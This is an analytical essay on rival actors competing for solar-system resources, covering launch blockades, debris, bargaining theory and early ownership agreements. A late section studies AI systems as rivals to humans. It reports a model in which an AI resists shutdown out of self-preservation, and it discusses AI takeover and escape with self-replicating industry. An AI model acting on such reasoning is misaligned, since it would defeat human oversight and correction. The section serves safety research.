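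Self-replicating industry removes much of this second advantage. If the interceptors stopped 99% of rockets, a rival that launched 100 would still have a 63% chance of getting at least one into space. That rocket might carry a factory able to copy itself. The rival would start with a hundredth of the machinery it had planned, which would set it back about four and a half years if the machinery doubled every eight months. The leader could also hunt for the factory, though it might have to search a great many asteroids. An imperfect blockade would therefore delay a rival but might not keep it out for good.

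### How rivals would respond

Stone and colleagues expect rivals to launch rockets faster than the interceptors can stop them, attack the interceptors, or threaten war on Earth. The podcast adds jamming, hacking, ground-based lasers and strikes on launch sites. Many countries would already have some of these means, because weapons designed to shoot down missiles can also shoot down satellites, as FPRI's *Nuclear Weapons in Space* (2025) points out.

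*Proliferate, Don't Obliterate* (Gupta and Reddie, 2023) argues that anti-satellite weapons matter less when the victim can quickly launch replacements. In a blockade this would favour the leader, since only the leader could launch freely. But the leader's launch sites are also on Earth, where rivals could threaten them with weapons that don't need to reach orbit.

The threat of war is probably the greatest obstacle to keeping rivals out. Shooting down another country's rockets would be an attack on that country. A system that could do it reliably might also stop some of that country's nuclear missiles, so a nuclear power would have good reason to act before the system was complete. Parrack expects the United States to build the capability but hold back from using it.

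A blockade might also develop out of an effort to protect satellites. An essay from the Hoover Institution argues that any rocket that rises above the atmosphere can attack a satellite, and that escorting every satellite is impractical. It concludes that a country can protect its satellites from physical attack only by controlling others' access to orbit. The essay probably understates the alternatives, such as spreading the work over thousands of cheap satellites. Still, a government that accepted its reasoning could end up restricting everyone else's launches without planning to monopolise the solar system. *Freedom in outer space at risk*, from the Canadian disarmament group Project Ploughshares, warns that space could become a restricted domain in this way, whether or not anyone builds the interceptors.

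### How likely a decisive lock-out is

Stone and colleagues divide the future into three cases.

| Case | Probability | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | About 10% | Power in space reflects power on Earth |
| Serious | About 85% | Growth in space gives the leader a large lead, to which lock-out adds a little, but a rival with enough resources could still recover |
| Decisive | About 5% | Hard lock-out gives the leader a decisive strategic advantage |

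This is much more cautious than one reader's interpretation of Stone's earlier forum post, *3 stages of competition for the long term future*, which was that whoever starts a Dyson swarm first has a high chance of dominating everyone else. The probabilities are judgements. Stone and colleagues' three cases add up to 100% without including the other ways they think an actor could plausibly gain a decisive advantage through space, so the total chance should be somewhat higher than 5%.

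The low figure for lock-out itself is reasonable if growth is fairly slow. A blockade becomes decisive only if the leader maintains it until its space industry outgrows everything on Earth. On Armstrong and Sandberg's schedule, nuclear-armed rivals would have to tolerate being shut out for at least ten years before the collectors matched humanity's power use. If the industry doubled every month, it would reach that level in little more than a year, and rivals might not yet have agreed on a response.

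Recovery also has a time limit, because the resources a rival needs to catch up double each time the leader doubles in size. If the rival had the resources to recover but did not use them soon enough, the serious case would slowly become close to the decisive one.

### Whether debris could close off space

Rivals might also lose access to space because of debris, with or without anyone intending it. In Forethought's *Space Debris and Launch Denial* (2025), Moorhouse estimates the danger to a rocket that passes through low Earth orbit on its way out. His model treats the region as a layer evenly filled with fragments and assumes that any hit destroys the rocket:

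expected collisions = n × σ × v × T,

where n is the number of dangerous fragments per cubic metre, σ is the area the rocket presents to them, v is their speed relative to the rocket, and T is the time the rocket spends in the layer. Moorhouse uses an area of 100 square metres and a crossing time of 500 seconds. From the rate at which satellites are lost to collisions, he estimates that each square metre meets about 10⁻¹¹ dangerous fragments per second. Multiplied together, these give 5 × 10⁻⁷ expected collisions, or about one lost rocket in two million launches. The risk is so low because a rocket spends eight minutes in a region where satellites stay for years.

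The danger would increase greatly after a runaway cascade, often called Kessler syndrome, in which fragments break up satellites and create more fragments. Moorhouse thinks a cascade would be more likely than not within ten years of an industrial explosion, if nobody got much better at avoiding or removing debris and operators kept breaking the rules on disposal. To estimate the danger after a cascade, he calculates the chance of getting through the debris without a collision as e^(−E), where E is the expected number of collisions.

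| Danger compared with today | Expected collisions per launch | Rockets that get through |
|---|---|---|
| Same as today | 0.0000005 | All but one in 2 million |
| 10,000 times | 0.005 | 99.5% |
| 500,000 times | 0.25 | 78% |
| 5 million times | 2.5 | 8% |

Moorhouse chose the third row as a case near the bad end of his range. Operators would need about 28% more launches for each success, which is expensive but far from prohibitive. (The study gives the chance of success as e⁻¹, or 37%, but the correct value is e^(−0.25), or 78%.) He concludes that even severe accidental debris would be unlikely to stop anyone from leaving Earth.

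At the top of the range, shown in the last row, operators would have to launch about 12 rockets for each one that got through, and some of the failures would add to the debris. Moorhouse argues that his range is pessimistic and that rockets could be better protected. They carry little shielding today because collisions are rare, but a thin outer sheet can break up a small fragment before it hits the main wall. The International Space Station has survived decades of small impacts with shields of this kind.

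The debris would be far more dangerous to satellites than to departing rockets. In the third row, a typical satellite would face about 100 fatal collisions a year, or one every four days. Rockets could still pass through low orbit, but satellites could not survive there for long. A leader that depended on orbital interceptors would lose them along with its data centres, so a cascade would probably end a blockade rather than strengthen it. Governments would also lose satellites that detect missile launches and verify arms control agreements, which Moorhouse thinks could make a nuclear first strike more tempting.

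He is somewhat more worried about an actor that settled beyond Earth and then deliberately spread debris to hold others back. But he expects shielding to make this very difficult, and preparations on the necessary scale would be hard to hide from inspectors. In the LessWrong thread *Could space debris block access to outer space*, he wrote that after studying debris he considered it "much less of a big deal" than he had feared, and he suspected there were better ways to block launches.

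### Blocking the sunlight

Once several actors had industry in space, a latecomer could take light from a leader by building closer to the Sun. If an inner swarm intercepted 30% of the Sun's light, collectors farther out would lose 30% of their light on average.

An inner swarm also needs much less material, because a sphere's area shrinks with the square of its radius. A complete sphere at a tenth of Earth's distance has a fifteenth the area of one at Mercury's distance. At equal thickness, it takes about four fewer doublings to build. An actor that started two and a half years late could therefore finish at the same time as a leader building at Mercury's distance.

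Heat sets a limit to this race. Take a flat black plate that faces the Sun and radiates heat from both sides. It settles at the temperature

T = (S / 2σ)^(1/4),

where S is the sunlight per square metre and σ is the Stefan–Boltzmann constant, 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ in standard units. At a tenth of the distance, the plate receives 100 times as much light and becomes about 3.2 times as hot.

| Distance from the Sun (Earth = 1) | Sunlight per m² | Temperature of black plate | Area of a full sphere (at Earth's distance = 1) |
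|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,369 W | 331 K | 1 |
| 0.39 (Mercury) | 9,100 W | 530 K | 0.15 |
| 0.1 | 137,000 W | 1,050 K | 0.01 |
| 0.05 | 548,000 W | 1,480 K | 0.0025 |

A complete sphere would be about 19% hotter than these plates, since its inner surface would radiate onto itself. Aluminium melts at 933 K, which a black plate reaches at about an eighth of Earth's distance from the Sun. Mirrors absorb less and could go closer, but the machinery that turns light into power still has to get rid of heat. NASA's Parker Solar Probe, which has come within about six million kilometres of the Sun's surface, keeps most of its solar panels folded behind a heat shield at that distance. An owner close to the Sun could use the light first but would probably turn less of it into power.

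Blocking sunlight is a clumsy way to harm a particular rival. The Sun is so large that a collector one kilometre wide, at a tenth of Earth's distance from the Sun, casts a full shadow only about 11 kilometres long. Beyond that, the collector would look like a small dark spot on the Sun. It would also circle the Sun every 12 days, passing in front of many different owners. To take a large share of one rival's light, an actor would have to cover a large part of the sky and dim the Sun for everyone farther out, including Earth.

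An outer owner whose sunlight is blocked could still get some power, because the energy the inner owner uses eventually leaves as infrared radiation. But less than 1% of the radiation from a sphere at 1,250 K has a wavelength short enough for silicon solar cells, so an outer owner that relied on silicon would lose nearly all its power and have to rebuild with different collectors.

A latecomer could shade a leader's solar collectors by building closer to the Sun, but this would help mainly if the leader had built too far out. A leader that understood this would fill the innermost practical orbits first. Doing so would take little material because the area there is so small, and a latecomer would then need materials that tolerate more heat to build inside those orbits.

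### Attack and defence inside the solar system

Near Earth, attackers seem to have the advantage because satellites are fragile and follow predictable paths. McClintock and colleagues note a perception that offence is dominant in space, and add that it can be hard to tell why a satellite is manoeuvring.

Farther out, a defender has more warning of an attack, since spacecraft take months to cross the inner solar system and are hard to hide while their engines are running. Beams of light cross it in minutes and give no warning, but they spread out, so an attacker would need enormous equipment to concentrate them on a distant target. The owner of a large swarm might already have such equipment for transmitting power.

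Much other space industry could also serve as a weapon. The American Foreign Policy Council's *Strategic Implications of Lunar Mass Drivers* (2026) makes this point about electromagnetic launchers that throw cargo off the Moon. They are not weapons by default, but nobody can tell whether one is a weapon until the owner reveals its intent. If most of an industry can be converted to fighting, its total size matters more than the number of weapons it has already built.

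Industry that copies itself is also hard to destroy for good. If an attack wiped out 90% of an industry that doubled every eight months, the survivors would replace the losses in about 27 months. A defender could spread its factories over many asteroids, and the attacker would have to find nearly all of them. But an undamaged attacker would keep growing during those 27 months, so a successful surprise attack on an equal rival would give it the same ten-to-one lead as starting 27 months earlier. The attacker could then strike again with a much larger force.

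The defender could not protect itself by threatening to wreck what the attacker wanted, because the main prize is sunlight, which no battle can damage. An attacker with self-copying factories could replace destroyed collectors within a few years. The exception is debris, since fragments of broken collectors could make the best orbits dangerous for the winner as well.

These considerations leave the balance between two actors in space unclear, but a defender confined to Earth would be much worse off. Suppose defence were so effective that an attacker needed 1,000 times as much power as the defender. Waste heat would limit the defender to about 8.5 × 10¹⁶ watts, half the sunlight that reaches Earth. The attacker would need 8.5 × 10¹⁹ watts, less than a four-millionth of the Sun's output. On Armstrong and Sandberg's schedule, it would have that much usable power after about 23 years, with another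 13 years of growth to come. In the comments on *3 stages of competition for the long term future*, Stone accordingly treats economic strength on Earth as a means of getting ahead in space or keeping others out of it.

The calculation assumes that the defender does nothing for 23 years. While the swarm was still small, rivals on Earth could build their own industry in space or attack the leader's launch sites and control centres. A much better AI on Earth might defeat the swarm's owner even after the swarm had grown. If the owner was a state, its rivals' missiles could still hit its cities, unless its interceptors worked far better than critics of Golden Dome expect. That threat to cities would not apply to an AI system that had moved all its machines off the planet.

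## Whether rivals would divide the resources or fight

A war over the solar system would harm both sides and still end in some division of the resources. If they could foresee that division, they could agree to it in advance and avoid the losses from fighting. The best-known account of why states sometimes fail to do this is *Rationalist Explanations for War*, by the political scientist James Fearon (1995).

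### The bargaining range

Suppose that A and B both want a prize worth 1, and that A would win all of it in a war with probability p. The war would also cause losses of a to A and b to B. On average, fighting is then worth p − a to A and 1 − p − b to B. If a deal gives A a share x and B the rest, A prefers the deal to war when x is more than p − a, and B prefers it when x is less than p + b. The shares between those two numbers form the bargaining range, the set of divisions that both sides prefer to fighting. Its width is a + b, the combined losses from the war.

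Suppose two rivals, A and B, both want the Sun's whole output. If they fight, A has a 60% chance of winning it all, and each side loses the equivalent of 10% of the output whether it wins or not. Fighting is then worth 50% of the output to A and 30% to B, so both would be better off with any deal that gives A between 50% and 70% and B the rest.

The result assumes that there is some true probability of A winning the war, that neither side likes gambling for its own sake, and that the prize can be divided in any proportion. Fearon considers all three assumptions fairly undemanding.

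The model measures losses from war relative to the value of the prize. In a war that cut off all the energy humanity now uses, the winner would lose energy equal to one part in 19 trillion of the Sun's output. If both sides cared only about energy, the bargaining range would shrink almost to a single point. Governments also care about lives and cities, so they might value what they would lose in a nuclear war as highly as the prize. If two evenly matched sides would each lose the equivalent of half the prize by fighting, the expected value of war would be zero for both, and each would prefer any division that left it something.

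Whenever war would cause losses, there are ways to divide the resources that both rivals should prefer to fighting. Rivals who fight must therefore have failed to agree on such a division or failed to trust that it would hold. Fearon examines private information, commitment problems and indivisible goods as possible reasons.

### What rivals hide from each other

Two sides that disagree about their relative strength may find no deal that both accept. Suppose A puts its chance of winning at 75%, while B puts A's chance at 50%. If each expects fighting to set it back by the equivalent of 10% of the resources, A will not take less than 65% of them and B will not give up more than 60%. In this example, no deal is possible whenever A's estimate exceeds B's by more than 20 percentage points.

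Rational rivals who disagree about who would win a war could settle the disagreement by showing each other their forces, but each gains by seeming stronger than it is, and some also gain by hiding their strength. Before the war of 1904, Japan's chief of staff thought an immediate attack on Russia had an even chance of success, while Russian leaders were almost certain they would win. Japan knew from its spies how weak Russia was in the region. According to Fearon, Japan could not use this knowledge to get a better deal, because Russia would not have believed a boast, and explaining the war plan would have helped Russia defeat it.

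Uncertainty about a rival's strength can lead to war even when the side making the offer knows how likely each possibility is. Suppose B thinks A is equally likely to have a 60% or an 85% chance of winning, and war would set each side back by 10% of the resources. Offering A 75% of the resources would satisfy it in both cases and leave B with 25%. Offering 50% would satisfy only the weaker A, but B would average 27.5%, even after accounting for war with the stronger A. If B cares only about its average, it will offer 50% and accept an even chance of war.

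Rivals in the solar system could measure some kinds of strength quite well. A swarm's waste heat shows roughly how much power its owner uses, but not how good the owner's AI is or how quickly a power-beaming system could become a weapon. The LessWrong essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* makes a similar point about Earth, where satellites can reveal the size of a data centre but not the algorithms running in it. According to the essay, this problem is likely to grow as developers keep their best models to themselves for longer.

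An actor could try to prove its strength by using it, for instance by vaporising an asteroid that nobody owned. Such a demonstration is hard to fake, but rivals also learn from it what they need to defend against. Fearon adds that a signal of willingness to fight must be something a bluffer would avoid, and the most convincing signals, such as mobilising an army, create a real risk of war.

But hidden information can't explain every war. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) points out that the two sides in a long civil war usually know each other's strength after a few years and keep fighting anyway. In the 1930s, Britain was unsure what Hitler wanted, and it became more willing to fight as it found out. Full knowledge of each other's strength and aims might also lead rivals in space to fight.

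### Prizes that cannot be divided

Most of the solar system's resources are easy to divide. Rivals could split sunlight into shares of almost any size, the asteroid belt has more than a million sizeable pieces, and the innermost orbits could be shared by allotting each rival a fixed number of collectors. If a single object is too important to split, one side can compensate the other with something else. Fearon notes that princes used to buy and sell provinces, and that Mafia bosses have drawn lots for building contracts to avoid fighting over them.

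Supremacy is the hardest prize to divide. Two actors can't both be able to dominate everyone else, and neither may be willing to accept any amount of sunlight in exchange for that position. Powell argues that rivals could still make a deal over such a prize. If one of them would have a 60% chance of winning it in a war, they could instead draw lots with the same odds and keep what the war would have destroyed.

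The loser of the draw would get nothing by accepting the result, while fighting would still be worth 0.3 to B or 0.5 to A. Each side therefore knows before the draw that the other would have no reason to accept losing. For this reason, Powell treats indivisibility as a commitment problem, one in which a deal fails because a party will later have the power and the motive to break it.

### Why a rising power cannot buy peace

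The commitment problem that matters most for the solar system arises when one side is about to become much stronger. Suppose A has just started a self-replicating industry in space and B has not. If they fought now, on Earth, each would have a 50% chance of winning, but if they waited until the industry had grown, A's chance would be 95%. War would reduce each side's payoff by 0.1 at either time, and there is very little sunlight to share until the industry has grown.

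1. If B attacks now, it gets 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 on average.
2. If B waits, A will later be able to get 0.95 − 0.1 = 0.85 by fighting, so it will never accept less than that.
3. A can therefore credibly promise B at most 0.15. It need not offer even this much, because by then fighting would be worth less than nothing to B.
4. B does better by attacking now.

A also gets only 0.4 from this war. It would gladly promise B half of the Sun's light to prevent it, and B would accept if it could trust A to keep the promise. But once A is strong, nothing will force it to do so. Neither side has to be greedy, mistaken or afraid of being attacked for this war to start. Fearon makes the general point that the declining side fears the peace it would have to accept later.

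Powell gives a condition for when this happens. Let M₁ and M₂ be what A and B can each secure now by fighting, M₁′ what A will be able to secure in the next period, V the total value of what they are dividing, and δ the weight they give to the next period compared with this one. War follows if

δM₁′ − M₁ > V − (M₁ + M₂).

The left side is the shift in power, and the right side is the surplus from peace. In the example, δ and V are both 1. The shift in power is 0.85 − 0.4 = 0.45, which exceeds the surplus of 1 − (0.4 + 0.4) = 0.2.

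| A's later chance of winning | Most that A can promise B | What B gets by attacking now | B's best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.50 | 0.40 | Wait, if A will share |
| 70% | 0.40 | 0.40 | Either |
| 80% | 0.30 | 0.40 | Attack |
| 95% | 0.15 | 0.40 | Attack |

How soon A would reach the danger point depends on how fast its machinery doubles. Suppose each side's chance of winning equals its share of all the machinery, and B's machinery stops growing. A's chance would then rise from 50% to 70% in 1.2 doublings, which would take about ten months if A doubles every eight months, or five weeks if it doubles every month. The rivals would have to reach a reliable agreement in that time.

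The example assumes that A has little to give B at the start. If the early resources were worth at least half as much as the later ones, A could avoid a fight by handing over all of them at once. Slow shifts of power are also less dangerous because the declining side can collect a lot before it becomes weak. Exponential growth makes early transfers difficult because most of the resources arrive late. On Armstrong and Sandberg's schedule, the swarm catches less than a thousandth of the Sun's light for the first 30 of its 36 years, so a leader would have little to offer except promises during the years when its rivals could still stop it.

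A could instead give away some of its future strength. Fearon points out that European states that gained territory sometimes let their rivals gain some too, which reduced the rivals' incentive to attack. If A gave B enough working factories to keep A's later chance of winning at 70%, A could expect at least 0.6, compared with 0.4 if B attacked now. This is the strongest selfish reason for a leader to share its technology, and it applies only while the rival can still do serious harm.

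### Other ways for a deal to fail

A large advantage from striking first has a similar effect. Fearon compares two gunslingers who both prefer peace to a duel but would each gain most by shooting the other in the back. Repeated dealings don't help, because the victim can't retaliate. If A's chance of winning is f when it strikes first and s when its rival does, no division is safe once f − s exceeds a + b.

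A surprise attack that destroyed 90% of an equal rival's industry would leave the attacker ten times as large as its rival. If chances of winning follow size, the side that struck first would have a 91% chance of winning (f) and the side struck first would have a 9% chance (s), and each side would need more than 80% of the prize to refrain from attacking. Scattering factories widely would reduce this danger. Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages often cause wars by themselves, since the states that fought in 1914 had lived at peace with the same weapons. He thinks these advantages mostly narrow the range of divisions both sides would accept and make other problems harder to solve.

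Territory creates a further problem when it is also a source of power. In 1939 Finland refused to give the Soviet Union some tiny islands, partly because it expected Stalin to use them to press for more. Nearly everything in the solar system is such territory, because an actor that gets an asteroid can turn it into factories. But Powell, building on Fearon's later work, finds that rivals can still avoid war if each small concession changes the odds of winning one only a little. The weaker side keeps making concessions and would never gain by fighting. If war would destroy a fifth of the prize, a single concession would have to change those odds by at least 25 percentage points to make war certain. Asteroids are therefore much safer to bargain over than Mercury, provided the rivals transfer them gradually.

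Peace can also require a large and permanent defence. In 1953 President Eisenhower wrote that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might drive the United States to war or dictatorship. Suppose that two equal owners of the Sun's light each had to devote a share g of their power to defence forever, while the winner of a war could disarm. Peace would be worth 0.5 × (1 − g) to each. If g is more than a fifth, that is less than the 0.4 each would get from fighting. Eisenhower did not start that war, and the two countries went on paying for deterrence for decades.

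These examples all treat a state or company as a single decision-maker. Powell also considers a ruling group whose hold on power depends on war. Suppose the group keeps 90% of its country's resources while it rules and 10% if it loses power. A war would destroy a fifth of the prize, and the country would win 60% of the time. Peace would give the group an even chance of staying in power, while victory would raise this to 90%. The group would then prefer peace only if its country got at least 79% of the prize, but the other side would give up at most 68%. For the country as a whole, any share from 48% to 68% would be at least as good as war. If a small group controlled the AI systems that ran an army, the rest of the country might be unable to object.

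### How much the model can predict

The preventive argument has some historical support. German leaders in 1914 were readier to risk war because they expected Russia to grow stronger, and Russia could not credibly promise to stay out of the Balkans once it was stronger. But Germany also hoped that Russia would back down, and Fearon thinks the fear of Russian growth probably made war more likely without being enough to cause it. *War Is in the Error Term* argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary but not sufficient for war, and compares explaining a particular war to explaining why a coin came up heads.

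Nuclear weapons are the main reason to think states would not attack each other. If B expected to lose 0.4 from retaliation instead of 0.1, attacking an equally strong A would be worth only 0.1, less than the 0.15 that A could promise. The expected loss would fall again if missile defences became reliable, or if the attacker were an AI system with nothing on Earth to lose.

### What AI could change

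**Verification.** AI systems could continuously watch every launch, asteroid and factory and check millions of records for signs of cheating, which would make forces harder to hide. This would not remove the preventive motive, since B in the example attacks because it knows how strong A will become. The essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* warns that greater openness can backfire in this way. Verification would help more if A had agreed to limit its growth, but inspectors would have to report a breach, and B would have to act on the report, before A's chance of winning passed 70%. With a one-month doubling time, yearly inspections would be too infrequent.

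**Shared forecasts.** Fearon relies on a game theory result that rational actors with the same information should reach the same estimate of who would win. He also admits that he knows of no clear case in which leaders in a crisis lowered their estimate of their own chances because the other side stood firm. Good AI advisers might correct such overconfidence. Rivals could also give their secrets to a sealed AI system that revealed only the likely winner, but each side would want to feed it false data and would need to be sure that the other had not tampered with it. Even an accurate forecast would not remove the risk of war created by a coming shift in power.

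**Agreement-keeping AI.** The most direct remedy for a commitment problem is to make the promise impossible to break. The same essay suggests lie detectors for leaders, and AI that refuses to help its own country disempower others. Lie detectors would show only what leaders intend today, and those leaders or their successors could change their minds once they were stronger. An AI system that ran all of A's factories and refused to exceed an agreed share would be much more useful. In Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe*, Delaney and Taylor propose a similar system for interstellar settlement, in which a superintelligent guard on each spacecraft would enforce a narrow code. They acknowledge that identical guards could all fail in the same way and that the surveillance would be pervasive.

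Inside the solar system, B would have to verify that such a guard would keep the agreement, that A could not retrain or replace it, and that A had no industry outside the guard's control. Nobody can yet verify the first of these for an advanced AI system. If people learned how, A and B could build the guard together and start it before the growth began. A promise to install one later would have the original problem.

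**Faster shifts of power.** The same progress would shorten the time available for all this. Those who order a war could also lose less by it, since robots would do the fighting. The essay puts the chance that a country that developed superintelligence alone would gain a decisive strategic advantage at more than 50%, and no other country could then hold it to a treaty. In the example, a 50% chance of a shift that large would be enough to tempt B to attack. Waiting would be worth at most 0.325 to B, even if nothing changed in the other half of cases and B then got an equal share.

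Better monitoring and forecasts are easier to test than AI that both sides trust to keep an agreement, so they seem likely to arrive first. They address hidden information, which is an easier problem than ensuring that agreements are kept. AI would probably make preventive war more tempting at first, but might later provide a way to prevent it.

### A sure share or a gamble on everything

So far A and B have valued resources linearly, meaning that twice as much sunlight is worth twice as much to them. Most people don't value resources this way. A fifth of the solar system would already be more than they could use, and the other four-fifths would add little.

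Valuing a share x at √x is one way to represent such diminishing gains. A sure fifth is then worth 0.45, while a one-in-five chance of everything is worth only 0.2. The chance of everything would have to be 45% to match the sure fifth. An actor with linear values values both options at 0.2, so it is indifferent between them. Any loss from the fighting itself will make it choose the sure fifth, but if its chance of winning rises to one in four and that loss is below 0.05, it will fight.

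Diminishing gains therefore widen the bargaining range, as Fearon notes. In the next table, A again has a 60% chance of winning. Costs are on a scale where owning everything is worth 1, and with diminishing gains, a share x of the resources is worth √x.

| How the rivals value resources | A's share in a peaceful deal, war costs 0.1 each | A's share, war costs nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Both linearly | 50–70% | Exactly 60% |
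| Both with diminishing gains | 25–91% | 36–84% |
| A linearly, B with diminishing gains | 50–91% | 60–84% |

In the last row, B's modest wants make peace easier but also let A demand up to 91%. A moderate government might therefore pretend to want everything, which brings back the problem of hidden information.

Diminishing gains also make peace easier when power is shifting. If both sides in the earlier example valued resources this way, A would later settle for 72% of the prize. The remaining 28% would be worth 0.53 to B, more than the 0.4 B would get by attacking now. Peace would become possible, but A would still have to choose to leave B that much when it could take everything.

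Diminishing gains from additional resources would do little to restrain a government that feared its neighbour, and an actor that wanted to run as many computations as possible would value each additional unit as much as the first.

### Humans and AI systems as rivals

The same questions apply when one of the rivals is an AI system. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein model humans and AI systems as two players. The AI systems have somewhat different goals from humans, can plan around what humans will do, and are roughly as powerful as humans. Under present law, such a system would be its developer's property. The developer would want to shut it down if a replacement shared more of the developer's goals. Expecting this, the system would have reason to resist.

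The result is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, though both would be better off if neither attacked. The following numbers are only illustrative.

| | The other side leaves you alone | The other side attacks |
|---|---|---|
| You leave it alone | 3 | 0 |
| You attack | 4 | 1 |

A treaty in which humans and AI promised not to destroy each other would not help, because if either side broke it, the other would no longer exist to sue. Salib and Goldstein also doubt that a right not to be shut down would help, because humans could not credibly promise to respect it as AI became more capable, and because it would benefit the AI only by making humans worse off.

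"AI Rights for Human Safety" proposes giving AI systems the rights to make contracts, own property and sue. Courts can enforce small contracts, such as an exchange of computing time for a new medicine, and both sides gain from each one. Suppose this trade adds 1 a year to each side's payoff as long as they remain at peace. After two years, mutual peace is worth 5, up from 3, while betrayal is still worth 4. This avoids Fearon's objection about gunslingers, because each side gains more by keeping the other alive, so restraint doesn't depend on the threat of retaliation. Mutual attack remains possible, since a side that expects to be attacked should still attack first, but both sides now have good reason to avoid it.

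This solution suits AI systems on Earth better than owners of a Dyson swarm. Salib and Goldstein exclude AI that could reliably overpower humanity, and say that such a system might need nothing from people. A space industry that made all its own parts would have little to buy from anyone, so two rival states with such industries would trade designs and knowledge more than goods. Trade could still help during the early decades, while space industry depended on chips and rockets from Earth.

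A different proposal would change what AI systems want. In Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill suggest training them to have sharply diminishing gains from resources. In their main example, wealth of w dollars is worth

u(w) = 1 − e^(−0.01w).

On this scale, $1,000 is worth 99.995% as much as the entire universe. If the AI has a 50% chance of taking over and a 51% chance of receiving a promised payment for cooperating, an offer of about $394 is enough to make it cooperate. An AI with linear values and the same chance of taking over would demand more than half of the universe, even if it trusted the offer completely.

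Promises of small payments are also more credible than a promise of half the universe, because humans could afford small payments at any time and could build a record of making them. Thornley and MacAskill recommend paying far more than the minimum, partly as a margin for error. They also warn against making AIs too risk-averse, because an AI that cared only about its first few dollars would rather steal $10 with near certainty than work for a larger but less certain sum.

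Their deal fails once the AI is more confident of winning than of being paid. An AI that had escaped with self-replicating machines would pass that point as its industry grew, so humans would have to reach an agreement early. The deal also does not restrain the people who own the AI. Thornley and MacAskill explain that employers can pay cautious workers to take risks for them, as hedge funds pay traders. In the same way, a government that wanted the whole Sun could use risk-averse AI systems to pursue it.

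Some evidence suggests that the training can work. Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, wrote descriptions of a risk-averse character and trained four open models of 9 to 31 billion parameters to behave accordingly. The models became substantially more cautious about money, even though they had not seen the test's format during training, and some of this caution carried over to choices about computing time and human lives. Google's Gemma models came close to matching copies that had the description in their prompt, but the Qwen models improved much less on the standard test. The largest Gemma model was too cautious on every question designed to catch excessive caution.

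The models were answering hypothetical questions and had no real chance to seize anything. In the forum thread *Risk-Averse AIs*, one of the proposal's two authors was unsure whether anyone could make superintelligent AI reliably risk-averse, especially in situations far from its training. Taking over the solar system would be an extreme example of such a situation.

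## Proposals to settle ownership in advance

Rivals who would never share the Sun's light once one of them was far ahead might still agree to share it now, while each could turn out to be the one left behind. 80,000 Hours' *Space governance* considers it especially promising to decide early how to resolve disputes over property in space, or even to allocate the property in advance. The case for doing this before an intelligence explosion runs as follows:

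1. Nobody yet knows who will lead, so a fair division appeals to everyone.
2. Once somebody leads, that actor will have no reason to share.
3. A rule adopted early can still bind the leader later.

The philosopher John Rawls asked what rules people would choose for a society if they didn't know what place they would have in it. Governments today face a real version of this uncertainty because they don't know who will lead in space. But they can make guesses, and those guesses affect which deals they would accept.

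### How much uncertainty a deal needs

If the leader will end up with everything, an actor that values resources linearly would give up its chance of leading only for a guaranteed share at least as large as that chance. An actor with diminishing gains, for which a share x is worth √x as in the earlier bargaining examples, would accept a guaranteed share as small as the square of its chance.

| Actor's chance of taking everything | Smallest share it accepts, linear values | Smallest share it accepts, diminishing gains |
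|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 1% |
| 50% | 50% | 25% |
| 70% | 70% | 49% |
| 90% | 90% | 81% |

Two rivals with diminishing gains could therefore agree to equal shares as long as neither had more than a 71% chance of winning. A stronger favourite would demand more than half, but a deal would still be possible, because a rival with a 10% chance would settle for 1%. Overconfidence is a bigger obstacle. If both rivals think they have a 75% chance, each wants at least 56%, so no division satisfies them both.

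The United States has some reason for confidence, since it may soon have about 99% of the world's launch capacity, according to Forethought's podcast on the subject. On 3 November 2026, President Trump issued a proclamation saying that America will lead humanity into space and that its citizens may settle the solar system under American law. Dinner (2026), in *Trump declares 'American space superiority for all eternity' in election night proclamation*, points out that it provides no money and gives federal agencies no instructions. Still, it suggests that the United States thinks it knows who will win. But launch capacity alone won't decide who builds the first self-replicating factory, and China installs more than half of the world's new industrial robots.

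Another difficulty is deciding what counts as fair. Under equal shares per person, Americans would receive about 4% of the solar system and Chinese people about 17%. An American government that cared only about its own citizens' total, and valued each additional gain less than the last, would accept 4% only if it thought its chance of taking everything was 20% or less. A formula that gave equal weight to population and economic output would raise the American share to about 15%, which the government would accept if it thought that chance was 39% or less. The great powers are probably uncertain enough about who would win to accept some agreement, but not one that ignores their present strength.

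### Whether a leader would share anyway

*3 stages of competition for the long term future* argues that the owner of a Dyson swarm would outmatch everyone on Earth. If so, nobody could force the owner to share, but it might still choose to, because even a very generous gift would take only a small fraction of its energy. Dividing 1% of the Sun's output equally among eight billion people would give each person about 24 times the power that all of humanity now uses.

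The second premise is therefore too strong. The argument needs only the claim that other people could not rely on the leader's generosity, which is much easier to defend. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* warns that even democracies could become autocratic once they no longer need human labour for their economies or armies. A government may sincerely intend to share today and be succeeded by one that does not.

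Leaders also attach conditions to giving up an advantage. In 1946 the United States, then the only country with nuclear weapons, offered to hand them over to an international authority, but only once inspections and controls were working. The Soviet Union refused.

### Whether an early rule can bind

The third premise faces the commitment problem, because a leader may later have both the power and the motive to break its promise. But technological leaders have sometimes accepted rules that reduced their control. Forethought's *What projects today could most improve a post-AGI world?* gives the example of Intelsat, the American-led organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites. Intelsat began in 1964 under interim agreements, which helped persuade other countries to join. Members started negotiating permanent agreements in 1969, and these took effect in 1973.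 The United States began with about 61% of the votes, but the permanent agreements capped each member's share at 40%.

The United States had a reason to accept this, since a global telephone network is worth little unless other countries join it. A self-sufficient industry in space would not need partners. Intelsat also took nine years to move from interim to permanent rules, and an industry that doubled every year would grow 512-fold in that time.

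An early rule could also bind actors by stopping any of them from becoming too large to punish, or by making sure that several received working factories before growth began. A rule that only recorded who owned what would depend almost entirely on the leader's goodwill.

### A promise between the United States and China

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse) includes power-sharing agreements among the measures that are feasible only before an intelligence explosion. The obvious parties are the United States and China. Each would promise that, if it came out ahead, it would respect the other's sovereignty and give it an agreed share of the gains.

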